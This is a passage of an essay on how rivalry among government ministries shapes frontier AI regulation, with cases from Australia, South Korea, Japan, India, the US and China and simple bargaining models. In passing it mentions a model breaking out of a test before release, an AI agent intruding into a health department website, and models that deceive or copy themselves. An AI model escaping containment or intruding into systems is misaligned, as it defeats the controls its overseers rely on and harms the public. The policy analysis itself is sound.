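Governments often set up working groups of several ministries to encourage such cooperation. Radtke and colleagues examined three in Germany, on climate adaptation, immigration and raw materials, using documents and 24 interviews. They found that a working group doesn't guarantee joint work, which depends largely on whether several ministries share the lead and whether all of them negotiate together. When one ministry leads alone, it can write its own views into the draft, and the others go back to protecting their own areas of responsibility.

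Joint work is also easier early on. Scharpf and Mohr cite telecommunications committees that found it relatively easy to agree on standards before a technology was introduced, but extremely difficult once competing products were on sale. Ministries might similarly find it easier to agree on rules for an AI capability before their client industries depend on it. Leicht's advice to postpone the fight over binding rules until the risks are easier to see therefore has a drawback, because more ministries will have an industry to protect by then.

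### Five ministries and one bill

Suppose five ministries are discussing a frontier AI law whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. The ministries would accept levels up to 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2, and the lead ministry proposes the strictest law that can pass.

Suppose five ministries are negotiating how strict an AI law should be, and each has a limit above which it will reject the law. If all five must agree, the law's strictness will be 2, because the most reluctant ministry rejects anything higher. If three are enough, it will be 6, which the ministries with limits of 9, 8 and 6 all accept. If the ministry that wants the strictest law can overrule the rest, it will be 9. The same ministries with the same views can therefore produce a weak law or a strict one, depending on the rule for settling their dispute.

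The two reluctant ministries feared losing business to rival countries. If those countries put binding rules on their own developers, the ministries' limits rise from 3 to 7 and from 2 to 6.

| Who must agree | Rivals have no binding rules | Rivals have binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| All five ministries | 2 | 6 |
| Any three | 6 | 7 |
| Only the keenest | 9 | 9 |

When other countries regulate, domestic rules become four points stricter if every ministry has a veto, one point stricter if three ministries are enough to pass them, and no stricter if the ministry keenest to regulate decides. So governments with the most internal vetoes should also be the most inclined to wait for other countries to act.

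Two countries that each have these five ministries and require unanimity will get stuck at 2, just as two parliaments can when each waits for the other. If one prime minister decides that the agreement of three ministries is enough, that country can move to 6. If that reassures the reluctant ministries in the other country, it can also move to 6, with all five of its ministries agreeing. Changing how one cabinet settles disputes could therefore bring both countries to 6, which might otherwise require a treaty.

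In this case, how much regulation the most reluctant ministry will accept depends on other countries' rules, so the quarrel between ministries results from a failure of coordination between countries.

The example considers only the law itself, so it leaves out a bargain the ministries may have missed. Suppose the ministries that want to move from 2 to 6 would gain 9 in total, and the reluctant ones would lose 7. The keen ministries could then offer something worth 8, such as support for a new computing centre or a concession in trade policy, and everyone would gain. But the money usually has to come from the finance ministry, which may itself be reluctant, and each ministry has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

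In a computer simulation by Scharpf and Mohr, a fairly small group that worked out its proposals jointly, while checking for outsiders' objections and compensating those it would harm, achieved much of the possible gain without endless negotiation. For frontier AI, that might mean the interior, justice and digital ministries writing a bill together and compensating the industry ministry. Unlike real ministries, the simulated actors had fixed preferences that a program could compare, so the result is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works.

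A single number for strictness also does not show a law's exemptions. A defence ministry may accept a strict law that exempts the armed forces, and a health ministry may accept the same law if it exempts hospitals. After enough of these deals, a strictly worded law can apply to very little.

### Australia: an industry minister against the economists

Governments usually don't publish drafts they abandon, so outsiders mostly learn about proposals that got far enough for a minister to announce them. One example is Australia's proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The industry department, under its then minister Ed Husic, proposed ten guardrails in September 2024. AI developers would have needed risk-management plans, tests, complaint procedures and third-party assessments, according to the local news site Region (2025).

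An industry department would not normally ask for such duties, and large technology companies objected to them. The minister evidently mattered more here than the department's usual clients did.

Opposition inside government came from the economic side. In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked the Productivity Commission, an independent advisory body, for reforms that would raise productivity. His terms of reference mentioned neither AI nor safety. The Commission published an interim report on 5 August 2025. HWL Ebsworth's *Productivity Commission Releases Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* contrasts the Commission's enthusiasm for the technology with the industry department's caution. The Commission wanted AI-specific regulation only as a last resort. In *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), the law firm Allens called this a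 "stop sign for economy-wide AI reform".

Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 abandoned the guardrails. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) describes this as a major reversal, which the government justified by arguing that existing law was sufficient. A week earlier, the government had announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, but after the reversal it no longer planned to make companies deal with any dangers the institute found.

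The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), followed on 10 December and sets out the reasoning in full. Laws against discrimination or unsafe medical devices already apply whatever technology a company uses. A separate AI law could duplicate them and could leave loopholes for people who cause the same harm by other means. The Commission therefore wanted each agency to complete a "gap analysis" of its own laws before the government considered anything broader.

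The Commission cites studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as evidence that regulation can go wrong. The studies found that European companies cut their data storage by 26 percent relative to American ones, and that the number of new apps entering the market fell by half. The Commission concedes that most of this evidence covers only the short term. The evidence also concerns a personal data law that applies to almost every company in Europe, so it has limited bearing on duties for a few frontier developers.

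Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, also argued that any Australian AI rules should match international ones, because the country imports much of its AI technology. But it found no international consensus. Countries and American states without AI-specific legislation accounted for 49 percent of the combined GDP of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, against 35 percent for those with broad laws. Other governments' hesitation gave the Commission a reason for Australia to hold back too.

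It's hard to say how much the Commission's advice mattered. The Commission has no veto, business was lobbying for the same outcome, and Husic had lost the industry portfolio before the decision. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that feedback on the guardrails also helped shape the plan. Most plausibly, the proposal lost its sponsor, and the Commission gave the remaining ministers a respectable argument for dropping it.

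The reversal lasted less than a year. The binding standards Albanese announced in November 2026 apply to frontier companies, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses throughout the economy. Fewer Australian businesses therefore have a reason to fight the new plan, and fewer ministries have an industry to defend. By then, OpenAI's agent had also got into a health department website. Albanese boasted of moving first, so he can hardly have been waiting for other countries to act.

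### South Korea and Japan: coordination without strict rules

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The science ministry leads on AI policy, enforces the act and runs the country's AI Safety Institute. In *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, DLA Piper expects other regulators to remain responsible for their own areas: the Personal Information Protection Commission for privacy, the Fair Trade Commission for competition, and a media and communications commission for its sector. A national committee under the president oversees AI policy as a whole.

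This division of powers didn't prevent a binding law, but it left much to arrange afterwards. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, preparations during 2025 were insufficient, although the government had set up the safety institute before the act passed. The Future of Privacy Forum lists alignment between the science ministry and the privacy regulator among the remaining challenges.

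South Korea's AI law gives the science ministry only weak power over companies. The minister can investigate them and order them to stop or correct a violation, but the fine for defying such an order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. That sum is trivial for a frontier developer. In April 2025, while his ministry was drafting the detailed regulations, the science minister reaffirmed that the government would keep regulation to a minimum, as the US International Trade Administration (2025) reported.

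The science ministry's job includes building up the Korean AI industry, so its preference for light rules is unsurprising. The National Assembly is also partly responsible, because it wrote the low maximum fine into the act. Both main parties supported the act, which was meant to promote the industry as well as make it safe.

In Japan the rivalry was between the economy ministry, METI, and the communications ministry, MIC. A timeline by CSIS (2025), a Washington research institute, shows that METI published its own AI governance guidelines in 2021 and 2022. In April 2024 the two ministries replaced their separate guidance with joint AI Guidelines for Business. Each ministry still has a stake in Japan's AI institutions, with the AI Safety Institute in an agency attached to METI and a Tokyo centre for international AI research in one attached to MIC.

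Parliament then put the prime minister in charge. The upper house passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025 (The Japan News, *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025). According to an outline by Japan's Cabinet Office, the prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister and can ask other agencies to cooperate. The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025 to discuss a draft national plan (Sakamaki, *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act*, 2025).

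Japan has one of the most complete arrangements of any government for coordinating ministries, but it has no enforceable duties on frontier developers. The act is meant to promote research and development, as its full title shows in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The cabinet approved the plan on 23 December 2025 with more than ¥1 trillion of investment in AI, according to Hamamoto, a columnist for a Japanese technology company. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called for such investment a few days earlier as a form of crisis management. The plan would also expand the safety institute towards 200 staff. In March 2026 METI and MIC extended their guidelines to AI agents, but the guidelines remain voluntary.

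Japan is therefore the strongest case against blaming ministries. Its leaders took charge of AI policy, made the ministries work together and chose to promote AI. Ministries could still have weakened the policy, since the headquarters includes every minister and the Japanese cabinet traditionally decides by unanimity. In the five-ministry example, that rule would still produce a 2. But no public sign has emerged that any minister wanted binding duties and lost, so a preference for growth is the simpler explanation.

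### India: one ministry's committee

India's IT ministry set up the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). The government's AI guidelines had asked for a body to align ministries and regulators around one strategy, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. The ministry's order names ten members. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is chairman, his junior minister is vice-chairman, and his ministry's top official convenes the meetings.

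The other seats go to the government's chief scientific and economic advisers, the head of its policy think tank, senior officials for telecommunications, economic affairs and science, and someone from the National Security Council's secretariat. The home, defence, law, commerce and foreign ministries have no seats of their own. This probably makes it easier to agree on a text, but the ministries responsible for policing and the courts may not see a proposal until the IT ministry asks them to clear it, which is when negative coordination begins.

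Business Standard, citing unnamed officials, reported that by July 2026 the group and its expert committee were discussing an AI law. They were considering whether developers of frontier models should be liable for what their models produce or keep the protection that Indian law gives internet intermediaries. They were also discussing a risk framework for companies launching new AI services. Both bodies wanted to start with high-impact sectors such as finance and public services, partly because Anthropic's Mythos could find weaknesses in old banking software.

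The people drafting the law will also have to answer for how quickly India adopts AI. Officials expected the group to direct most AI funding to a few uses that could show results within 12 to 18 months. The expert committee has members from three industry associations, and one of its stated reasons for setting up an AI safety institute quickly was to speed up India's access to frontier models. A strict law is still possible, and the official who discussed liability thought it unfair for developers to escape responsibility as mere providers of tools.

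Radtke and colleagues' findings suggest that India's arrangement will produce less joint drafting than the label "inter-ministerial" implies, because one ministry has the chair, the convener and the expert committee. Sharing the lead among two or three ministries matters more for joint drafting than adding members to the group.

### The case for divided authority

Many people who work on regulation consider the involvement of several ministries a safeguard rather than a nuisance. A second ministry may notice that a draft contradicts another law or imposes a duty that is impossible to meet. Companies also find it harder to capture several regulators than one. A health regulator knows things about medical devices that no central AI office is likely to learn.

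Evidence from the four countries supports the argument from knowledge most strongly. Australia's medicines regulator reviewed its own legislation and found it largely appropriate for AI in medical products, but listed definitions and responsibilities that needed more work. The Productivity Commission recommends that review as a template. For South Korea, ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) argues that the national committee should set strategy and allocate money but lose its power to dictate regulatory changes. It argues that rules for medical, financial and driving systems should come from the ministries that know those fields. ITIF, an American think tank, generally favours light regulation of technology, but its point about expertise also applies to strict rules.

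Regulating AI sector by sector works less well for frontier models, since their worst risks don't belong to any one sector. The Commission's gap analysis starts with how people use AI, or soon will. A model that breaks out of a test before its release is not yet in use, and no hospital or bank regulator is responsible for it. If each agency reviews only its own laws, they may all correctly report few gaps without anyone having examined the developer.

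South Korea also offers some support for the argument about capture. Its privacy regulator investigated the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and issued recommendations under data protection law before the AI Basic Act took effect. It didn't have to wait for a science ministry that wanted minimal regulation. But independent regulators can also treat companies unfairly, as when shipping and telecommunications companies faced cartel cases over conduct that other public agencies had guided.

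Concentrating power in one ministry would remove such conflicts, but a strong lead ministry with a mandate for growth may be worse than a divided government. South Korea's science ministry led on AI policy and controlled the investigators and the safety institute, yet its minister promised as little regulation as possible. In Japan, the whole government coordinated in support of a law meant to promote AI. In India, the ministry drafting the law must also show quick economic results. Australia's industry department was the exception in proposing strict duties, but they were dropped soon after the minister who wanted them left.

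Four countries are too few to show whether weak rules result from the lead ministry's task or from the politicians who chose that ministry. A government that mainly wants growth will give AI to a growth ministry, and the weak rules that follow would reflect the government's own preference. Even so, the choice can outlast the politicians, because a ministry keeps its staff, clients and habits when the government's view of the risk changes.

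One remedy is to have one body promote an industry and another enforce the rules on it. Japan did this with nuclear power, but only after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Until then, its nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted the industry.

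## Who decides on frontier AI in Washington and Beijing

The United States also gives one office two conflicting jobs. The Commerce Department's testing centre evaluates frontier models for danger, and it represents American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It cannot block a model's release. In China, the regulator that can hold back a model specialises in policing what people read online. Most leading developers answer to one of these two governments, so how each government assigns these responsibilities affects other countries too.

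### The expertise-authority gap

In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026), the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies able to test frontier models are not the ones with the power to act. A government needs to bring together five functions, and neither the United States nor China has a body that combines them all.

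| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Commerce's testing centre; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes; technical bodies that support the cyberspace regulator |
| National-security review | National Security Agency (NSA), Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, National Cyber Director | Ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
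| Industrial policy | Commerce; White House science office | Planning commission; industry and science ministries |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury for talks with China | Foreign ministry; commerce ministry for trade |
| Political authorisation | The president and White House staff | Xi Jinping and the party commissions below him |

Several of these bodies belong in more than one row. The NSA, for instance, has considerable AI expertise of its own.

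An official who can block models but can't test them has to treat them all alike. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model does 5 units of harm to the public, and blocking a safe one does 1 unit. Releasing every model then does an average of 0.5 units of harm per model, while blocking every model does 0.9, so the official releases them all.

Suppose the official now has a test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Blocking only the flagged models results in an average loss of 0.14, of which 0.05 comes from dangerous models the test misses and 0.09 from safe ones it flags.

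If a frightening incident then convinces the official that a dangerous release would cause a loss of 10, releasing everything has an average loss of 1.0, and an official without a test does better to block everything. An official with the test keeps the same policy as before, at an average loss of 0.19. An authority without expertise is therefore prone to switch abruptly from leaving companies alone to blocking safe models.

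Testers without authority can only give the developer their results. In this example, a flagged model has an even chance of being dangerous, and the developer loses 1 by holding it back. If it releases a dangerous model, the public loses 5 and the developer bears a fifth of that. Its average loss from releasing the flagged model is 0.5, so it releases the model. Some developers will hold back anyway, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos, but the testers can't count on it.

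### The testing centre loses two directors

The testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. It is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Asia Society considers it the federal government's largest pool of expertise on evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it test advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary.

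In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House pushed him out four days later over his time at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned in July. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

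Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one. It is reasonable to worry about letting them judge a former employer's products, but if the government rules them out, it will struggle to fill the post with anyone who can do the work.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, with company executives in the Oval Office. He cancelled the event because he didn't like the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

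Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable differences. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other partners, down from up to 90 in the draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Secretary of Commerce, whose department has the testing centre, to the list of officials to consult.

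The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order mentions the director of NIST among those to consult, but not the testing centre.

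Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government early access and help choose the trusted partners who get access next. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or permit. It does impose duties on the government's own departments. The Secretary of Homeland Security, for example, had 30 days to issue binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian agencies.

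The order narrows the gap between expertise and authority on cyber risks, because the NSA understands hacking and now decides which models are covered. It does much less to narrow that gap for other dangers. The order does not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen unless the model is also good at cyber operations. The Energy Department's laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a classified setting since April 2024, but the order gives them no specific role.

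Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August. Hours before they briefed companies on it, the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A developer not invited to the briefing might therefore have had to decide whether to join the framework without having read it.

### Who wants to lead in Washington

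Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, played a large part in drafting the order and has tried to make his White House office the lead agency on frontier models. Asia Society considers the office a poor fit for that role because it normally works on defending networks and infrastructure. The NSA has far more influence in the government and will probably insist on a say in when companies release models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is close to the president and leads trade negotiations with China, but his small staff has little background in AI.

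Commerce has both the testers and export controls. In June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that foreign adversaries and others could get around the model's safeguards. NDTV reports that the block also covered Mythos and lasted nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

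This episode doesn't fit well with the Asia Society's claim that specific federal powers over frontier models are "basically non-existent". The government took a leading model off the market, although it had to use a law meant for other purposes. It has no public standard for when it will do this. Outsiders can't tell how much testing lay behind the decision, so it could have been a careful response to evidence or the sort of lurch expected from the example.

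In June, officials also reportedly told the testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. The pause was probably short or partial, because by the time Fall left in July the centre had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The officials may have been more concerned about results for American models.

In July the White House started Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part but the centre did not, another sign of the centre's weak position.

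The departments appear to have cooperated as well as fought over territory. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that in about April Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the centre with him. If so, Commerce had asked one of its main rivals to help run the centre before the order existed. Sharing control didn't settle much, since a White House official was still complaining about coordination with Commerce in October.

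### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). At the time, the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

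Two months later it was still voluntary, but it had some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed with officials on 3 December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces a process for making sure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
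- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for its controls. Each will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

The auditors can therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the companies are responsible for those standards. An auditor may still find problems that a company's staff have missed or kept quiet about, but the Accord doesn't give the government a way to make the company fix them.

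Companies may face some indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue those that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed to have passed its audit could end up in court, but one that missed a deadline and admitted it would not face that risk.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members.

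Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives details from a charter that the White House had not published. Clayton has three deputies, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on risks, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. It must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

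Such a duty would be modest by the standards of California or New York, but it would be the first binding federal rule of its kind under this president. The Force can only recommend it. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, complained that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress's authority. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has cited how financial regulators manage risk. But that comparison offers limited support for a voluntary approach, because the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission can punish companies that don't cooperate.

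The Force puts one person in charge of coordination but does less to provide technical expertise. Nobody on the Hindustan Times' list of members comes from Commerce or its testing centre, so Clayton will need technical advice from elsewhere in the government or from the companies. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to stop criminals and foreign states from misusing American AI. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general as saying that this task force will help the department work with Clayton.

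### The testing centre since October

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump ordered agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order doesn't require changes to existing regulations or contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

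The centre's powers are no greater under the new name. NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing, whose job is to make voluntary agreements, run unclassified evaluations and help write voluntary standards. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks". The examples are cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, but not loss of control over a model. Companies are free to ignore the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which is where the Hugging Face breach began.

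NIST's description of the centre does not include a budget. The Asia Society reports that the centre's agreements with developers have strengthened the case for substantially more funding, because it is supposed to independently assess systems that cost billions of dollars to train.

The bigger change may be a transfer of staff. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. That would put experts closer to the people who make decisions, as the Asia Society's analysis recommends. It could also leave the centre with fewer experienced people, and testers who work near the president's staff may find it harder to publish awkward results.

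Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre or change its job, but it wouldn't by itself give the centre power over model releases.

### Who regulates AI in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator of online content, algorithms and data. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have to register with it, and developers of large language models have to pass a security assessment. Several other bodies also claim a role in AI policy.

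The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has become more influential, but it concentrates on data centres, chips and investment. The Ministry of Public Security polices cybercrime and network security, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and threats to the state. The foreign ministry represents China at international meetings, though it lacks the rank, money and technical staff to direct the others. The commerce ministry controls exports, and the planning agency can step in in sufficiently sensitive cases.

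In China, Communist Party commissions rank above the ministries. The cyberspace regulator answers to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The regulator's director, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the commission's office and is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, so AI regulation is closely tied to control of information. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on both that commission and the party's national security commission.

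Other leaders oversee science and growth. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, coordinates state programmes in AI and semiconductors through the Central Science and Technology Commission. Another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, has influence over the industry ministry. The armed forces have their own channel through the Central Military Commission.

According to the Asia Society, Xi has deliberately divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders since the 2022 Party Congress, instead of putting it under a single chain of command. This is plausible, but much of the evidence is about who holds which post. Outsiders rarely learn what these people say to one another, so any account of how they bargain involves guesswork.

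### Fragmented authoritarianism

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the classic account of such bargaining in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy decisions, including those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges Dam. They found that below the top leaders, many bodies shared authority and could not give each other orders. A ministry and a province, for instance, have the same rank. Supporters of a project had to win agreement from one agency after another, often in return for money or changes to the plan. When agencies couldn't agree, they took the dispute to someone above them, or the project stalled. Political scientists call this model fragmented authoritarianism.

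The model can hold even when leaders are strong, because they can settle almost any dispute but have time for only a few. Decisions are therefore likely to be quick when the leaders' wishes are clear and one agency is plainly responsible, and slow when a subject falls under many agencies and nobody senior has made a choice.

China's proposed general AI law has moved slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the healthy development of AI. China's legislature then added an article to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, that supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of risks but sets no detailed duties for developers. In July 2026, the Asia Society said that China lacked an overall policy on frontier AI.

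A general AI law in China would have to settle which agency leads, and any agency that expects another to be chosen has a reason to delay it. But Chinese leaders may not have wanted a general law. Narrow rules are easier to change when the technology changes, and a sweeping law might have discouraged investment. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### Why China's divided agencies still wrote rules

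Rivalry between agencies has not prevented regulation in China, which has been one of the fastest regulators of AI in the world. The Chinese cyberspace regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media were in force by then, and rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in 2025. The EU, by comparison, took about three years to pass its AI Act.

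Rivalry did affect the text. The cyberspace regulator issued the 2023 draft alone, but seven bodies signed the final version, including the planning commission and the science and industry ministries. The final rules exempted research and internal use and dropped a specific scale of fines. Companies had only to improve the accuracy of their models' output, where the draft had required it to be accurate. The controls on political content stayed. This looks a lot like negative coordination, in which only the provisions that no ministry objects to survive.

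China regulated chatbots quickly partly because no agency was going to argue against controlling political content. The party's leaders had made that priority clear long before chatbots existed, and the cyberspace regulator already had the staff and procedures. Chatbots gave the regulator more to check, but it didn't have to persuade anyone that checking was worthwhile.

The other reason is that Chinese ministries can issue binding rules under broad existing laws, without new legislation. Writing a rule is an effective way for a ministry to claim a new subject, so rivalry can produce more regulation. An American agency needs authority from a statute, and Congress hasn't passed one for frontier models. When Commerce, the NSA and the National Cyber Director compete, it is mostly for places in a voluntary process.

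This difference explains only part of the contrast. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national security, to order companies to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. His threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the later state laws. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main change between 2023 and 2026 was the president, since Washington's agencies were about equally divided in both years and Congress had passed no frontier AI law in either.

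The June order is further evidence of this. Trump personally delayed it because he feared for the American lead, and the signed text rules out using it to create a licensing system. The quarrels in Washington affected who runs the tests and how well the voluntary arrangements work, but Trump's own preference better explains why they are voluntary. His remark about China suggests that this preference comes partly from fear of a rival. The Chinese rules don't seem to have reassured him, perhaps because they mostly concern content and do little to slow developers' progress on capability.

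### Whether China's rules reach frontier risks

The 2023 rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally, so they wouldn't cover an accident like the Hugging Face breach. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap.

The security assessments are also mostly about content. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. The standard advises developers to pay attention to biological weapons, malicious software and systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no comparable pass mark for these. Training a chatbot to refuse questions about making weapons would help somewhat, at least until someone finds a way around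 the refusals.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses the most serious risks more directly. Its second version, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it grades risks by severity. But the September 2026 version is still not binding, and the licences in the October draft would apply to exports, not to what companies do within China.

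China also has fewer people who can test for these dangers. Its counterpart to the American testing centre, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities and institutes that doesn't test models itself. Some of its members do, and in 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers, published a framework for managing frontier risks. According to Asia Society, these institutes don't seem to have the links with cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions. They also haven't worked as closely with developers as the American centre has.

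China's cyberspace administration held back ERNIE Bot, and it could in principle do the same to a model that helped people build weapons. Beijing would mainly have to change what the administration checks for when it assesses models, and find people able to do the checking. That is a smaller legal step than Washington would need, but it depends on Xi or someone close to him deciding that these risks deserve the attention that political content already gets.

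## Why a government without a law at home is a weak negotiator

When two governments negotiate over frontier AI, each has to judge whether the other can do what it promises. The Asia Society predicted in July 2026 that talks between Washington and Beijing would suffer from a shortage of agencies able to carry out an agreement, even when both presidents wanted one. Most of the other reasons a government might doubt its partner depend on what the other government has passed into law.

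### How a promise can fail

A legislature may refuse to ratify a treaty that its government has signed. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against the kind of climate deal that became the Kyoto Protocol. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and the United States never joined.

The next government may reverse an international commitment that no domestic law backs. President Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that his successor could revoke it. President Trump withdrew in 2018. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht considers the deal perhaps the best model for a future agreement on AI, because it was narrow and China and Russia backed it, but he concedes that it did not last.

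A government may also have no agency that can do what it promised. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The China specialist Paul Triolo points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report such incidents. California already requires this and New York's requirement starts in January 2027, but those reports go to state offices. A federal official who wanted to warn Beijing about an accident would probably have to rely on the company to volunteer the information.

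Finally, a government is easier to refuse when it asks others to do what it has not done itself. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests while American diplomats were urging India and Pakistan to sign it. Neither country has signed. India had objected to the treaty since 1996, so the vote may have changed nothing, but American diplomats could no longer cite their own country's example. They would have a similar problem now asking China to make its developers test for biological risks before release, because no federal law requires that of American companies.

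### Credible commitments and audience costs

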